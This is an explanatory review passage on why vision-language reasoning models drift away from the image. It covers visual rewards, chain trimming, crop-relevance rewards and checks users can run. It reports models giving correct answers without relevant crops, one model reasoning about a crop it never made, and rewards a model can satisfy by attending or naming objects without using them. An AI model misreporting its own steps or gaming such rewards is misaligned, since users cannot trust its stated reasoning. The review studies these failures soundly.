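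On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, accuracy rose from 56.3% with the vision model alone to 78.2% with the pair. But the text model reached 67.7% from a single caption, so about half of the improvement may come from the text model being a better reasoner. Zhang and colleagues also paired two newer models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-8B, which reached 53.6% on M3CoT. They didn't report Qwen3-VL-8B's own score on M3CoT, so it is unclear whether splitting the work still helps. The method takes more than 20 seconds per question, much longer than ReGround, though the two studies used different questions and equipment.

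### Training the model to keep using the image

Remember-R1 leaves the model's use unchanged and puts the whole cost into training. In addition to the usual reward for a correct answer, Chen and colleagues use three visual rewards:

- The model earns more for mentioning things that are visible in the image, especially late in its response.
- It earns more if its attention to the image holds up towards the end.
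- It earns more if that attention falls on the regions relevant to the question, again with extra weight on later steps.

The second reward is

reward = 1 + image's attention share near the end − its share near the start

To calculate the other two, the researchers had a vision-language model annotate 38,657 training examples with keywords and boxes, which people then checked. These are results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B:

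| Training | MathVista | MathVision | MMStar | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 20.9 | 54.7 | 65.2 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 60.2 | 21.1 | 56.2 | 64.8 |
| Visual rewards added | 65.5 | 24.7 | 59.5 | 65.9 |

On MathVista, ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for 8.3 of the 13.6 points gained, and the visual rewards account for the other 5.3. The visual rewards add only 1.1 points on RealWorldQA, the benchmark that depends most on perceiving details, so they seem to improve the model's reasoning about images more than its perception of them.

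Attention to the image still fell during reasoning, though more slowly than in the original model. The slower decline is weak evidence of better grounding, because the training rewarded attention directly and a model can attend to an image without using it. A response can also earn the keyword reward by naming objects that don't affect its answer. A test with altered images would show whether the answers depend more on what the image contains. Xu, Zhao and colleagues trained on paired documents, which targets that dependence more directly than these rewards do.

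C3PO, the method from *Seeing Through the Chain*, instead trains the model on trimmed versions of its own reasoning chains. The model first writes chains for a set of images. Another program scores how informative each token is, and Fang and colleagues delete the lowest-scoring 10%, mostly function words and transitions. They then train the model to produce the trimmed chains with its original answers.

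In the next stage, a stronger model, Qwen3-VL, corrects the chains using the image, the question and the right answer. The trained model learns to prefer the corrected chain to its own original and to two deliberately bad ones. The researchers produce one bad chain by hiding parts of the image and the other by telling the model to rely on its expectations.

C3PO reduced errors in all five reasoning models tested. The share of image descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell from 40.7% to 35.3% for Orsta-R1, from 44.0% to 40.0% for MM-Eureka and from 36.7% to 35.0% for R1-OneVision. The test used 300 images, so R1-OneVision's drop amounts to only about five descriptions. In a separate test, descriptions generally became longer and more detailed while containing fewer errors, so the improvement wasn't just a result of shorter descriptions.

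C3PO shortens the chains, but it provides little evidence about whether length causes errors, because removing a tenth of the tokens hardly changes dilution. In the earlier worked example, cutting the reasoning from 1,000 tokens to 900 would raise the image's share of attention only from 48% to 50%. Of the trimming levels tested on Orsta-R1, 10% worked best, so cutting more did not help further.

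### Crops that miss the object

A model with a cropping tool can enlarge part of an image, which should help it see small details. But a correct answer after a crop doesn't show that the crop helped. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, on V*, a benchmark about small objects in large images. For each correct answer, GPT-4o judged whether any of the model's crops showed an object the question asked about. At least one crop did for 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's. A third model, Thyme, called its tools in fewer than 10% of its attempts and sometimes reasoned about a cropped image it had never made.

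Hou and colleagues suggest that the models often guess from clues in the text, such as the answer options. That is possible, but the models could see the original image throughout, so they may have used it even when their answers didn't depend on the crop.

A stricter test is to remove or alter the crop. *FaithEyes* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier studies that did this. In one, corrupting the intermediate images left the models' predictions almost unchanged. In the other, a model did nearly as well without the crops, and when answering it attended more to the original image than to the crops. In these cases, a model that uses tools may score well because of something other than what the tools return, such as its additional training.

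Hou and colleagues blame rewards that count only the answer or the use of a tool. In training CodeV, a 7-billion-parameter model, they also had a judge reward each image crop that helped with the question. They gave the judge the question and the crop but not the model's reasoning. CodeV produced a relevant crop about 1.3 to 2 times as often as other models that regularly used tools. The gain in accuracy is more informative, since the training rewarded something very similar to producing relevant crops. When the same starting model was trained with rewards for answers alone, it averaged 51.2 on reasoning and 67.5 on perception. With the crop reward added, it averaged 54.2 and 69.7. The two stages of training took 543 GPU hours.

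FaithEyes also uses the verdict on each crop while the model is working. The same model, in a separate role, judges whether the crop helps and explains why. If the crop doesn't help, the program discards it and returns only the explanation, so the model can try another region or go back to the full image. Wang and colleagues report more relevant crops and less computation when the model runs, with accuracy similar to or better than that of earlier models.

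In the first test, existing models received verdicts on whether a crop was useful, without being retrained. Thyme's accuracy on V* rose from 82.7% to 85.8%. DeepEyes rose from 84.3% to 86.2% on V* but fell from 70.4% to 68.1% on another benchmark of high-resolution images. These verdicts came from a 235-billion-parameter model that gave reasons for each one, so some of the benefit may have come from what that model said about the crop rather than from the verdict itself.

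### What users and developers can do now

Most of these remedies are out of reach for someone using a finished commercial model, but some checks need no retraining.

**It helps to compare reasoning budgets on your own task**, because results from another task may be misleading. More reasoning made GPT-5's summaries more faithful in Vectara's test but made GPT-5.4's clinical notes worse in Faisal's. A good comparison uses the same prompt and documents throughout, includes the lowest setting available, and repeats each case several times so that chance differences are less likely to look like an effect of reasoning. It also helps to count unsupported statements and omissions separately, which Faisal's scores did not do.

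**Changing the evidence can show whether the answer depends on it.** Xu, Zhao and colleagues did this with research papers. A reader can do the same with a contract, a chart or a patient record by changing the decisive fact and every mention that depends on it. The original answer should be the one most people would expect, since that is where the model in that study most often kept its old answer. Each version needs a new conversation, so that the model can't repeat what it wrote before. Running both versions at a low and a high reasoning budget tests for drift, since the answer should change with the evidence at both. A test of an agent should include both correct and misleading tool results, as Zhang, Wan and colleagues' test did.

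**Users can ask for exact quotations.** They can't impose RecaLLM's copying rule on a closed model, but they can search the document to check whether a quotation appears in it. As with a recall span, someone still has to judge whether the quotation is relevant. For long prompts, users can also put the quotations and the question into a new prompt. Doing this greatly improved Mistral's accuracy on math problems in the study by Du and colleagues.

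**You can ask for a re-check in a new turn.** In VisualSwap, this worked far better than the model's own statement that it would look again, though it doesn't help every model. ReGround's results suggest naming the detail to check, such as the height of the third bar, without hinting at the answer. You can also start again without the old reasoning. Four Qwen models corrected more of their errors that way, but it can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. If the two answers differ, it's worth checking the evidence yourself before accepting the newer one.
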